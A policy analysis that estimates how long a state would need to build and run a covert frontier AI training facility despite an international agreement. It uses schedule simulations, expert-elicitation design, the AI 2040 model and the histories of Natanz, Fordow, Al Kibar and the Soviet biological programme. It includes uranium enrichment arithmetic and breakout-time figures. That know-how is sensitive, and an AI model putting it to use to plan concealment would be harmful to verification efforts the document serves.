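The computation threshold for frontier training keeps rising while a covert team works. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the threshold would nearly double over a 145-day run and rise 25-fold over two years of construction. The informal figures for 2026 and 2028 imply a slightly slower rise, about 15-fold in two years.

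Even a training run of the right size can produce a disappointing model if the training methods are poor. Transformer notes that testers did not find Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Finding those improvements takes far more computing than the final run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and split its computing that year roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. Half of that total would be about 870,000 H100e for research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A covert project with 100,000 H100e would have about a ninth as much for experiments and training runs combined.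 If it reserved half its chips for experiments, its main run would take 290 days instead of 145.

Some research needs very little computing. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett finding that developers could have produced around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100e. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. A covert team could copy the ideas with little computing and still need large experiments to learn which ones suit its own cluster.

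Companies with less computing power have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Transformer estimates that America has about a tenfold advantage in computing power, and that this gives it a lead of about seven months in capabilities. DeepSeek claims its V4 model is only three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). But these companies work in the open and can learn from published research and the leaders' products, so an isolated team could be much further behind.

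### Better algorithms and borrowed models

As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same performance. Epoch AI estimates a threefold reduction each year, with a range of two to six. After two years at the threefold rate, a team could match the performance of a run of 5 × 10^26 operations with about a ninth of the computation. On 100,000 H100e, this would take 16 days instead of 145. The run would still not be at frontier scale, because other developers would use the same methods with more chips.

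An agreement could slow algorithmic progress. If governments made frontier research illegal, Scher expects research effort to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, although he calls the figure speculative. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors explains that the plan restricts algorithmic progress but lets computing power grow because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. A hidden team could still do its own research, and Scher notes that AI systems may eventually do most of that work, which would make a small staff less of a limit.

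A team could save the most time by starting with an openly published or stolen model, which would let it skip most of pretraining and go straight to reinforcement learning. By the central estimates above, this would shorten the stage by five or six months. The result would depend on how good the original model was. The project would not have completed a frontier-scale run of its own, but that would matter little to a government worried about what the model can do.

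### Starting early or waiting for more chips

A team with some of its chips has to decide whether to start training or wait for the rest. For the run of 5 × 10^26 operations, 100,000 H100e take 145 days and 500,000 take 29, so the team finishes sooner by waiting only if the larger cluster is ready within 116 days. For a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, the limit rises to about 300 days, because extra chips save more time on a larger run.

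The team could also start early and add chips as they arrive, which Epoch AI believes is possible with engineering effort. If it started with 100,000 H100e and added 40,000 a month, it would finish the smaller run in about three months. Waiting until it had 500,000 H100e would delay the start by ten months.

Better algorithms provide another reason to wait. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, and a run would take *T* months if it started today, a team that waits *d* months finishes after:

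*d* + *T* × 3^(−*d*/12) months

Delaying the start of a run helps only while the run would still take more than 12 ÷ ln 3, or about 11, months. Epoch AI also counts improvements in chip performance per dollar, about 1.35-fold a year, and gets a limit of 8.6 months (range 6 to 14). The longer limit applies to a covert project that can't exchange its chips for better ones.

At 100,000 H100e, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes less than five months, so the team should start as soon as its software works. At 10,000 H100e, the run would take 48 months. Waiting 16 months for better algorithms would shorten the run to 11 months, so the team would finish after 27 months in total. If an agreement slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, the best wait would be 14 months and the team would finish after 44 months, only four months sooner than if it had started at once.

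## Combining the stages, and where experts disagree

Each stage of a covert project has its own range of possible durations. Planners of large projects often use a simulation to combine such ranges. Adding up all the low estimates, and then all the high ones, would give a poor guide to the total because some tasks overlap and few projects have good luck or bad luck at every step.

### How a simulation produces a total

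The analyst lists the tasks and works out which ones have to finish before others can start. Crews can't put up a building until someone chooses a site, and training can't start until the building has power and the chips are in it. The analyst then gives each task a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible duration is.

A computer draws a random duration for each task, calculates when the project would finish, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result. An 80% range runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so a tenth of the simulated projects finish before the range and a tenth finish after it.

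Suppose the first draw gives nine months for planning, 20 for construction, 11 for chip supply and 13 for operation, and that chip supply and construction start at the same time. The chips arrive nine months before the building is ready, which saves no time, so the project takes 9 + 20 + 13 = 42 months. In the next draw, the chips might arrive after the building is finished. After thousands of draws, the analyst can count how often each task was on the critical path. Better information about a task that is rarely on it would hardly change the estimated total.

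The US Navy used an early version of this method, without the random draws, to plan its Polaris missile programme in the late 1950s. It estimated the total time from the single path that looked longest. That estimate is too short when another path takes almost as long, because a delay on either one can hold up the project.

### An illustrative project

This example uses round numbers to show the arithmetic. Chip supply and construction start together, and each has a median of 12 months and an 80% range of 6 to 24. Both distributions are lognormal, so a task is as likely to take less than half its median time as more than double. A lognormal suits building work because a 12-month task can run two years late but can't finish more than a year early.

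When two parallel tasks each have a median duration of 12 months, each has a 50% chance of being complete by month 12. If the durations are independent, the chance that both are complete by then is 50% × 50%, or 25%. The combined chance reaches 50% when each task has about a 71% chance of being complete, which happens at around month 16. The combined median is therefore about 16 months, with an 80% range of 9 to 29 months.

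A fourfold range for chip supply is realistic, since the top of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for chip smuggling into China is more than five times the bottom. If the same proportional uncertainty applies to the 2025 inflow, a project that received a quarter of those chips would need 4 to 23 months to collect 100,000 H100e.

The full example adds planning before these two tasks and operation after them:

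total = planning + the longer of (construction, chip supply) + operation

| Task | Starts when | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The state decides to build | 12 months | 6–24 months |
| Construction | Planning ends | 12 months | 6–24 months |
| Chip supply | Planning ends | 12 months | 6–24 months |
| Operation | The building and chips are both ready | 10 months | 5–20 months |

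Adding the medians along one path gives 12 + 12 + 10 = 34 months. A simulation with independent delays would give a median of about 41 months and an 80% range of about 28 to 61. Only about a quarter of the simulated projects would finish within 34 months.

About four of the seven extra months come from waiting for the later of the building and the chips. The rest come from long delays adding more time than quick work can save. The range is also much narrower than the 17 to 68 months you get by adding up all the low figures and all the high figures separately, because a delay in one task often coincides with good progress in another.

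The estimate also depends on the order of the tasks. If the state starts collecting chips when it decides to build, instead of waiting until planning ends, the median falls to about 38 months. Chip supply is then on the critical path in about one in eight simulated projects, down from half. A project that needs 1 million H100e could wait so long for chips that faster planning or construction would hardly help.

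### Delays with a common cause

The example so far treats delays as unrelated, but many would share causes. An inexperienced project manager could slow planning, construction and installation. A shortage of vetted electricians could delay the substation first and the server halls later. Secrecy probably strengthens these links, because a small group of trusted people and suppliers would handle more of the work. The builder might also stop all work for several months if it suspected someone had noticed the site.

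Analysts measure the strength of such links with a correlation, which here runs from 0, for unrelated delays, to 1, for delays that always rise and fall together. The table shows approximate figures for the same four tasks, with only the correlation between their delays changing.

| Correlation between delays | Median | 80% range | Chance of finishing within 2 years | Chance of taking over 5 years |
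|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 months | 28–61 months | 3% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 38 months | 22–67 months | 14% | 15% |
| 1 | 34 months | 17–68 months | 26% | 15% |

The median falls as delays at different stages become more correlated, partly because the chips and the building are then ready at more similar times. Correlation has a much larger effect on the chance of finishing early. The project finishes within two years about 3% of the time if the delays are unrelated, but 14% of the time if their correlation is 0.5, because a well-run project would then tend to go quickly at every stage.

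A government relying on an agreement would care about that early part of the range. Analysts who assume independent delays because the calculation is easier could make a fast covert project look several times less likely than it is. There are no public data on how strongly delays are correlated in secret construction. The middle row is a reasonable default, but an analyst should also report the other two.

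### Totals for a facility with 100,000 H100e

The same method works with the ranges estimated for each stage. The table compares two starting positions, treating the low and high estimates as 80% ranges with a correlation of 0.5. It assumes that enough chips are available when the building gets power, and that the team then completes a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the Grok 4 run.

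| Starting position | Time before operation | Operation | Median total | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State site with enough power and a building to convert | 3–6 months of planning, then 4–12 of conversion | 5–19 months | 21 months | 14–35 months |
| New site that needs large transformers or turbines | 6–12 months of planning, then 24–36 for equipment, alongside 12–30 of construction | 5–19 months | 48 months | 37–65 months |

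For the new site, adding the earlier pre-construction range of 18 to 36 months to the construction range would give a median about seven months longer than the simulation's. That pre-construction range includes the part of the equipment wait that remains after one year of construction. If construction takes longer than a year, more of the wait overlaps with it, and simple addition counts those months twice. The simulation avoids this by starting construction and the equipment wait at the same time and using the later of the two finishing dates.

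Neither row includes the extra year that vetting and discreet purchasing could add in a bad case. If none of that year overlapped with other work, the median for the new site would rise to about five years.

The chip assumption is more demanding for the converted building, which could have power about 11 months after the decision. A state without a stockpile would need to acquire about 9,000 H100e a month to have enough chips by then. The new site would take more than three years to get power, so about 2,700 a month would be enough.

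Both totals are for a training run of fixed size, so they best estimate the time needed for a frontier-scale run if an agreement has already stopped the largest runs from growing.

The two medians differ by 27 months, mostly because of the power equipment. The technical work after the site gets power takes about the same time in both cases.

### Comparing the total with similar projects

A simulation includes only the problems that the analyst thought of. Another method, prediction from a reference class, avoids this by basing the estimate on how long comparable projects took from start to finish. Those durations already include unforeseen delays from bad weather, failed inspections and missing parts.

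The simulated median of 48 months for a new site can be checked against a Carnegie estimate for a 100 MW American data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated about 24 months from project approval to first operation. Adding 6 to 12 months for choosing the site and preparing a design, plus the central estimate of 10 months for operation, would bring the total to 40 to 46 months, without any allowance for secrecy.

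The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rely partly on Epoch AI's database of openly built sites. If those sites were built unusually fast, both estimates are too short. The Carnegie researchers also made upward adjustments, so their estimate already reflects some judgement.

The choice of reference class can change the answer more than any later calculation. A class containing only Colossus 1 would suggest four months for construction. Picking out a company's best project can also mislead. Meta set a record with a project that used fabric structures, but SynMax found that Meta's average build time across its 11 projects was longer than the industry average. A state that could match Meta's best project once would not necessarily do so when building its covert facility.

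Delays at other data centres give some idea of how often planned dates slip. According to Sightline Climate figures relayed by Archdesk, a construction software company, 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 slipped, and developers quietly postponed the operating dates of a further 10%. An analyst who accepted the announced dates would have been wrong about more than a third of the capacity.

These figures show how often projects were late, but not by how much. The developer of the Ajman project in the UAE extended its schedule from 15 months to 26, about 1.7 times the original length. One project is far too few to support a general rule, and this one was still unfinished when the developer set the new date.

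Analysts should apply such a ratio only to a plan that assumes normal progress. If a covert builder planned for 21 months, the same proportional overrun would bring the total to about 36. But the ranges behind the table's 21-month median already allow for delays, so multiplying that median by 1.7 would count many of them twice.

An analyst could also skip both methods and ask an experienced builder for one overall figure. This takes little time, and the answer may reflect knowledge that the builder would find hard to divide into stages. But others can't check how the builder reached the figure. Two builders who answer "three years" may have different reasons, and it would be unclear how new evidence about electrical transformers or chip smuggling should change either answer.

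For a covert facility, the simulation is the most useful of the three methods because the quality of the evidence differs so much between stages. Open projects provide decent evidence on construction, but the effects of secrecy are mostly guesswork. Keeping the stages separate lets an analyst replace one guess without redoing the whole estimate. Comparing the result with the total time similar projects took can then show whether the list of tasks has left out something large.

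### The AI 2040 model

The most developed public model of covert AI projects accompanies the AI 2040 scenario, *Plan A*. The AI Futures Project recommends the agreement in the scenario but presents its effects as predictions, so critics can fairly test the estimates for covert projects as forecasts.

The model concerns how far a hidden project could advance in AI while the agreement lasts, not how long a facility would take to build. Its main parts fit together as follows.

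The calculation starts with the number of chips that China could hide by the date of the agreement, with a median estimate of 1.5 million H100e. A detection estimate then accounts for the chance that the United States later discovers the project. The number of hidden chips also limits the speed of research, because a team with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that having a tenth of the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

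At the central rate, progress that would take one year with full computing power would take six years with a tenth of it. If a second tenfold cut slowed progress by the same factor, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would need 36 years. This calculation ignores what the project could learn or steal from others, but it shows why the group expects a small covert project to need a long time.

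Information from outside could shorten that time. The project might learn better algorithms from open research, steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or use distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the scenario, the countries in the agreement quickly become confident in their defences against weight theft and resume building more capable models in January 2030. The group says this date isn't essential, because the countries could stay paused for longer. But the plan depends on the countries eventually agreeing about whether weight theft is possible.

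The number of hidden chips is a major source of uncertainty, since the top of the group's 80% range is 14 times the bottom. Under the central relationship between computing power and speed, a project at the top would advance about eight times as fast as one at the bottom. The group says most of its uncertainty about this relationship comes from not knowing how quickly AI software is improving today.

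Building time affects this model mainly by delaying the start, because hidden chips can't be used for much research until they have a building and power. A project with a converted building might start about a year after the decision, while one that needs a new site might start after more than three years. This difference is significant but not decisive, because the group expects a covert project to need a decade or more. It would matter much more if the project could steal an AI model already close to the frontier.

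The group thinks further work could significantly improve the analysis. Its members had different intuitions about the covert-project model as a whole, and the group doesn't report how much they disagreed on any single input. The published intervals are still useful, but readers shouldn't treat them as survey results.

### Asking specialists stage by stage

Expert elicitation could measure this disagreement. The organisers recruit people with relevant experience, give them the same evidence, and ask each one privately for a low, a median and a high estimate. The participants then compare their reasons and revise their answers privately, so that a confident speaker has less influence over the rest. The organisers combine the answers and publish the spread.

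Nobody appears to have published a survey of specialists on how long each stage of building a covert AI facility would take. The existing evidence comes from small research teams, interviews with people in the industry and surveys about ordinary data centres. Anyone reporting what "the experts" believe therefore needs to say who those experts are and how they were asked.

A useful survey would need several kinds of specialist. Data centre engineers know how long crews need to install a cooling plant, but few have worked on a secret site. Former intelligence officers may know how secrecy slows a project but have no experience with large AI clusters. Chip analysts can assess a state's chip supply, and engineers who have run large training jobs can assess the operation stage. Asking every participant about every stage would mix informed estimates with guesses, so the organisers should let people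 skip questions or record how well they know each subject.

The questions would also have to specify the data centre's size, the starting stock of chips, the site and the end point. The organisers could ask, for example: "A state has 100,000 H100e in storage and a disused factory with enough power. How many months will pass between the start of conversion and the first electricity reaching a server?" They could then repeat the question for an open project. The ratio between each specialist's two answers would show by what factor they think secrecy lengthens the work.

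The makeup of the panel matters because answers can differ by occupation, as they did in a survey of the open industry. The law firm Foley asked respondents about obstacles to data centre development up to 2030, and 54% named the availability and redundancy of energy as the greatest. But the top obstacle was permitting for developers (53%), supply chains for providers (65%) and construction costs for operators (50%).

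Each group probably named the problem it meets most often in its work. A panel made up mostly of developers might therefore expect a covert facility to wait a long time for permits, even though a state could exempt its own project. The survey covered obstacles but not how long they would last.

### Why estimates differ

Some disagreements would disappear if people defined their terms. The table starts from the illustrative project, with delays treated as independent, and changes one assumption at a time.

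| Assumption | Median |
|---|---|
| Original example | 41 months |
| The clock covers only construction | 12 months |
| The project ends when it breaks a limit of 10^24 operations, after two months of installation | 32 months |
| The state already has the chips | 37 months |
| The state already has a site with power, so planning takes 3–6 months | 32 months |
| Every task takes 50% longer | 62 months |

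The second and third rows define the same project differently, so one person could estimate one year and another three and a half years even if they agreed on every task.

A more substantial disagreement arises because experts consider different actors. China has many AI chips, its own chip designers and an electricity supply that is growing quickly. A smaller state might have the money but still need foreign chips, contractors and transformers. An estimate for China can't be applied to that state without adjustment, and a single figure for "a state" hides the difference.

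Even for one country, specialists may disagree about existing resources, with one assuming an empty field and another a state-owned industrial site with a working substation. This difference changes the total estimate for 100,000 H100e by more than two years. Outside researchers may never see the intelligence that could show which assumption is right.

Experts' views on how competent a state would be are harder to reconcile. One specialist may expect strong central direction, with the government able to reassign the best engineers and put its own project first in every queue. Another may expect officials to hide mistakes from their superiors and order equipment that doesn't fit. Both can cite real governments. The AI Futures Project assumes that both sides perform competently, which makes its chip estimate clearer but leaves out the chance that either side performs badly.

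A specialist's view of the state's competence would also affect several stages at once. Specialists who expect a capable state will probably give shorter estimates for planning, construction and training than those who expect a clumsy one. The organisers would lose this pattern if they averaged each stage separately before running the simulation, so they should calculate a total from each person's answers and then combine the totals.

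### How an average can hide a split

Suppose two specialists estimate how long it would take to build a covert facility with 100,000 H100e. One assumes a state site that already has power and gives a median of 21 months, with an 80% range of 14 to 35. The other assumes a new site and gives a median of 48 months, with a range of 37 to 65. The average of their medians is about 35 months.

A government that planned for 35 months would be planning for a case that both specialists consider unlikely. The first gives only about a 10% chance that the project takes longer, and the second gives less than a 10% chance that it finishes that soon.

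The method of averaging also changes how likely a fast project appears. If the organisers average the two low estimates, and separately the two high ones, the combined range is about 26 to 50 months, which implies less than a 10% chance of finishing within two years. If they average the specialists' probabilities instead, that chance is about 30%, because the first specialist gives 60% and the second gives almost none.

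Averaging the probabilities is the better method here because the specialists disagree about which site the state has, and either could be right. The 30% figure keeps open the possibility of a fast project, which averaging the ranges almost removes. The clearest report would give the total for each kind of site and then a separate probability that the state has a suitable one.

A larger panel would not automatically fix the problem, because many of its members would have read the same sources, including Epoch AI's database and accounts of Colossus 1. If the errors of 20 specialists had a correlation of 0.5, their average estimate would be about as accurate as that of two specialists with unrelated errors. Five people with different kinds of experience could be more informative than 20 from the same field.

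### The record of similar forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, 80% ranges should contain the true answer about 80% of the time. Nobody can test this for forecasts about covert training facilities, because there is no public list of completed projects to compare them with.

Epoch AI's 1 GW forecasts for five open campuses in 2026 were close to its later estimates. This is only a partial test, and it doesn't show that anyone can forecast a covert project, because Epoch AI made the forecasts less than a year ahead, for sites already under construction and visible from space. Analysts of a covert project would have to forecast several years ahead without knowing where the site was.

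Because Epoch AI can record a milestone late, a forecaster who predicted the true date could also appear to have been too early.

Survey organisers could test participants by asking about open data centres whose completion dates the organisers know but the participants don't. They could then give more weight to people whose ranges contained the right answers without being uselessly wide. This would take many questions. With only 13, one for each site in Epoch AI's database at launch, a forecaster whose 80% ranges were perfectly calibrated would still get eight or fewer dates within those ranges about 10% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose 80% ranges contained the right date only 60% of the time would get nine or more about 35% of the time.

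Good results on such questions would support a specialist's estimates for construction and installation, but they would be much weaker evidence for that person's estimate of how much time secrecy adds. Someone could predict the completion of American campuses to within a month without knowing how much longer the same work takes when most of the crew don't know what they are building.

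## What covert weapons programmes can and cannot teach

No hidden training facilities are on record, so the nearest test of these estimates is the history of covert weapons programmes, in which states built large technical sites and hid them from inspectors and foreign intelligence services, sometimes for many years. That history gives a rough check on how much time secrecy adds, but it is a poor guide to total build time, because a uranium plant and a data centre differ in ways that can make the AI project faster or slower.

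### Five programmes and their dates

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, usually by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor. Biological weapons need less distinctive equipment, mostly laboratories and fermentation tanks like those used to make vaccines.

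The dates below follow official accounts and standard histories. The dates of the first known work are the least certain.

| Programme | First known work | Construction | Operation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (centrifuges) | 1985 | From about 2001 | First tests with gas in 2003, enrichment in 2006 | August 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran (centrifuges) | Disputed; Iran says 2007 | From 2006 or earlier | December 2011 | September 2009 |
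| Al Kibar, Syria (reactor) | Possibly 1997 | From 2001 | Never | Israel bombed it in September 2007 |
| Tarmiya, Iraq (magnetic enrichment) | 1982 | From about 1987 | 1990 | Mid-1991 |
| Soviet biological weapons, expanded programme | About 1973 | 1970s and 1980s, at many sites | 1970s onwards | Accident in 1979, defector in 1989, admission in 1992 |

Iran secretly revived its nuclear work in the mid-1980s and later obtained centrifuge designs from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, according to the encyclopedia article *History of the nuclear program of Iran*. Dissidents revealed the Natanz enrichment site in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) links Iran's acknowledgement of its centrifuge programme to a visit by the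 agency's head in February 2003. In September 2004 the IAEA's governing board was still pressing Iran for help in understanding the programme's full extent.

The UK Foreign Office's *Iran Nuclear* describes up to 18 years of Iranian work on nuclear fuel, much of it undeclared for many years. An analyst who counted from the start of construction at Natanz would have missed about 16 years of preparation.

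Fordow is a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced it. American officials said they had watched the site for years. Iran said it decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed construction in 2006 and some activity as early as 2002.

American intelligence officials described Al Kibar in April 2008, seven months after Israeli aircraft destroyed it. They believed that Syria and North Korea had begun nuclear cooperation as early as 1997. Satellite images showed a plain square building with no obvious purpose, and the officials were not confident that it held a reactor until 2007, after they obtained photographs of the interior. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

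Iraq turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that other states discovered the programme only through Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to sites that inspectors already visited.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists accepted this explanation. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. For the ten years between the leak and his defection, Western governments had a strong clue that the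 programme existed but could not confirm it.

### What the dates suggest about building time

Iraq took about three years from the start of construction at Tarmiya to first operation, and Iran took about five at Fordow. Al Kibar was still not running after six years. Natanz took about two years to reach its first tests and five to begin sustained enrichment, but Iran suspended the work for more than two of those five years during negotiations. All of these times are longer than the central estimates for a covert training facility, which are 6 to 9 months for a conversion and 15 to 24 months for a new building.

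The gap is wider if we count from the first known work, which gives eight years for Iraq and 21 for Natanz. Much of the extra time went into learning to make the equipment, since Iran had drawings for its centrifuges long before it had thousands of working machines. A state that already has finished AI chips can skip this step, but one that wanted to make its own in a hidden factory would face the same sort of delay as Iran.

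Fordow is the closest match to a covert data centre, because Iran had already learned to build and run centrifuges at Natanz. Exposure doesn't seem to have slowed the project much. The plant opened in 2011, as Iran had told inspectors in 2009 that it would.

Comparing hidden plants with similar undisguised ones gives a rough measure of how much secrecy slows construction. Al Kibar closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which took about six years to build, from around 1980 to 1986. The European company Urenco built an enrichment plant in New Mexico in just under four years, from August 2006 to June 2010, while Fordow took about five. These pairs imply that a hidden plant takes between 1 and 1.3 times as long to build as an undisguised one.

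The comparison has weaknesses. Urenco's plant is far larger than Fordow, so the ratio for plants of equal size would be higher, and North Korea did not build Yongbyon under commercial pressure. Still, the nuclear pairs give no reason to raise the ratios implied by the central estimates for a training facility, which are about 1.5 to 2.3 for a conversion and 1 to 1.6 for a new building.

A more recent Iranian site gives less reason to trust forecasts. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory* (2021) reported an estimate that Iran was 18 to 24 months from completing an underground centrifuge assembly hall in a mountain just south of Natanz, which would have meant completion by mid-2023. The site appears to be the one now called Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), which draws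 on six years of radar and optical images, found that work there had moved from excavation to what was probably construction inside the mountain.

Six years is longer than the high estimate of four for a new underground training site, so that estimate is not especially cautious, even though Iran may have enlarged its plans and had to work through sanctions and a war. Pickaxe Mountain also shows the limits of a long series of images, because analysts could follow the tunnel entrances and roads for years but still had to infer what was happening inside.

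### Breakout time and its AI equivalent

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb, using centrifuges and uranium it already has. It leaves out the years spent building the plant and the time needed to turn the uranium into a usable weapon. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country's breakout time at about a year. By 2023 American officials estimated it at less than two weeks, although Iran's programme was by then decades old.

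The figure can fall so far because most of the work comes early. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units:

work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

*P*, *W* and *F* are the weights of the product, waste and starting uranium in kilograms, and *p*, *w* and *f* are their shares of uranium-235. Making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units if the waste contains 0.3%. It takes about 56 if the starting uranium is enriched to 60% and the waste contains 20%. A plant that performs 5,000 units a year would need nearly 12 months in the first case and about four days in the second, plus time to rearrange the centrifuges.

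*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares chips to uranium because both are scarce inputs that governments can control. For estimating time, chips are more like centrifuges, because they do the processing without being used up, and a state can start a second training run on them as soon as the first is finished. The counterpart of enriched uranium is a partly trained model, which stores work already done.

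The next table compares nuclear and AI programmes on that basis. The nuclear figures are for 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from the plant just described. The AI figures are central estimates for a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100e.

| What the state already has | Nuclear material | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| A working plant and partly processed material | About 4 days | About 2 months, starting from an existing model |
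| A working plant and raw material | About 12 months | About 8 months, including trial runs |
| Equipment but no plant | About 5 years, judging by Fordow | 21 months with a suitable state site, 48 with a new one |

The middle rows of both columns correspond to breakout, while analysts of covert facilities are trying to estimate the bottom row. Quoting an AI breakout time of eight months as the length of the whole project would leave out at least a year.

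Iraq tried both to enrich its own uranium and to divert material it already had. After eight years of work, its enrichment plants were still far from producing enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Following its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection, and hoped to have enough for a bomb within months. The war stopped the effort in January 1991.

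Iran's position after the strikes of June 2025 was roughly the reverse. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* judged that the main sites at Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan were largely destroyed. Yet CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran* cites the American vice president's suggestion that Iran probably still had 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough by the formula above for about nine bombs. CSIS expected that Iran would need a new enrichment site, more capacity to assemble centrifuges, and metallurgy facilities to make a weapon. Iran's shortest route to a bomb therefore came to depend on how long these would take to build. A state with 100,000 chips in storage and no data centre with the power to run them would be in the same position.

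### Comparing the two kinds of project

Some differences change how long an AI project takes, and others change only how easily outsiders can find it.

| Feature | Nuclear programme | AI project | Effect on the AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Several makers for each controlled item | One to three firms at many steps | Slower, unless the state already has chips |
| Commercial uses | Limited | Very large market for most inputs | Faster, and harder to see |
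| Physical signals | Little power, but traces of uranium | Much power and heat, but no lasting residue | Easier to notice, harder to prove |
| Ageing | Enriched uranium keeps for decades | Chips fall behind within years | Slower to reach the frontier |
| Goal | Fixed amount of material | Rises each year unless an agreement freezes it | Slower to reach the frontier |
| Skills | Making and running specialised machines | Running machines that others made | Faster |
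| Splitting among sites | Possible, with special equipment at each | Possible, with slower training | Harder to see, and somewhat slower |

Belfield reports that 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the items controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, whereas many of the steps in making an AI chip are each carried out by a single company. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so a government could control these without restricting the rest of the market. Such controls would slow a builder who still needs chips, but not a state that already owns them. Belfield judged in 2024 that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant", but the figures for smuggling into China have made that judgement out of date.

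Almost everything else in a data centre has ordinary buyers. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that the world had about 500 data centres with more than 10 MW of capacity, and the number has surely grown since. By contrast, little more than a dozen countries enrich uranium. A purchase of centrifuge parts can be suspicious by itself, while an order for chillers usually isn't. A covert AI project should therefore be able to use experienced commercial suppliers more often than Iraq or Iran could, though any vetting of them would use up some of the time saved.

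Power use makes a covert training site easier to detect than a covert centrifuge plant. Modern centrifuges need about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, so a plant that performs 5,000 units a year draws around 30 kilowatts to run them. Even if older machines used ten times as much, the total would stay below 1 megawatt. A training site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts and must get rid of the heat. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI searches satellite images for the cooling equipment that data centres use.

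Heavy power use is still ambiguous evidence. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors investigate every site with unusually high consumption, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. A nuclear inspector who gets into a suspect building can wipe surfaces to test for uranium particles, a method the IAEA adopted after its failure in Iraq. AI training leaves no such residue, so an inspector who arrives after a run has ended depends mainly on records and witnesses.

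A slow AI project is much less useful than a slow nuclear one because the computation needed to train a frontier model keeps growing. A bomb needs no more uranium today than it did when Iran began its programme. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computation used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that growth continued, the requirement would rise almost 1,200-fold during a project that took as long as Fordow.

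Nuclear programmes took so long partly because they needed skills as well as parts. Libya bought centrifuge components from the Khan network but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. An AI team could also fail to get a large cluster running, but its chips arrive finished and tested. A covert training run might need a core team of only a few hundred people, plus builders, whereas the Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands.

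A smaller staff also means fewer people who could reveal the programme. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them. This applies mainly to laboratories testing ideas, since a frontier-scale training run still needs a large building, a large power supply and cooling.

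Splitting a covert project across many sites changes what investigators have to work out. The Soviet Union spread its biological weapons work over dozens of institutes and factories, many with real civilian products. A War on the Rocks article similarly describes finding a hidden cluster as a detection problem, but finding a training run spread over several firms or countries as an accounting problem, since investigators may know about every site without realising that the sites are working together.

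### Telling prohibited uses from permitted ones

Governments found it easier to agree on inspections for some weapons than for others, possibly because of differences in the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposed two measures of these differences. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer inspections to detect cheating. Those inspections expose more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely integrated.

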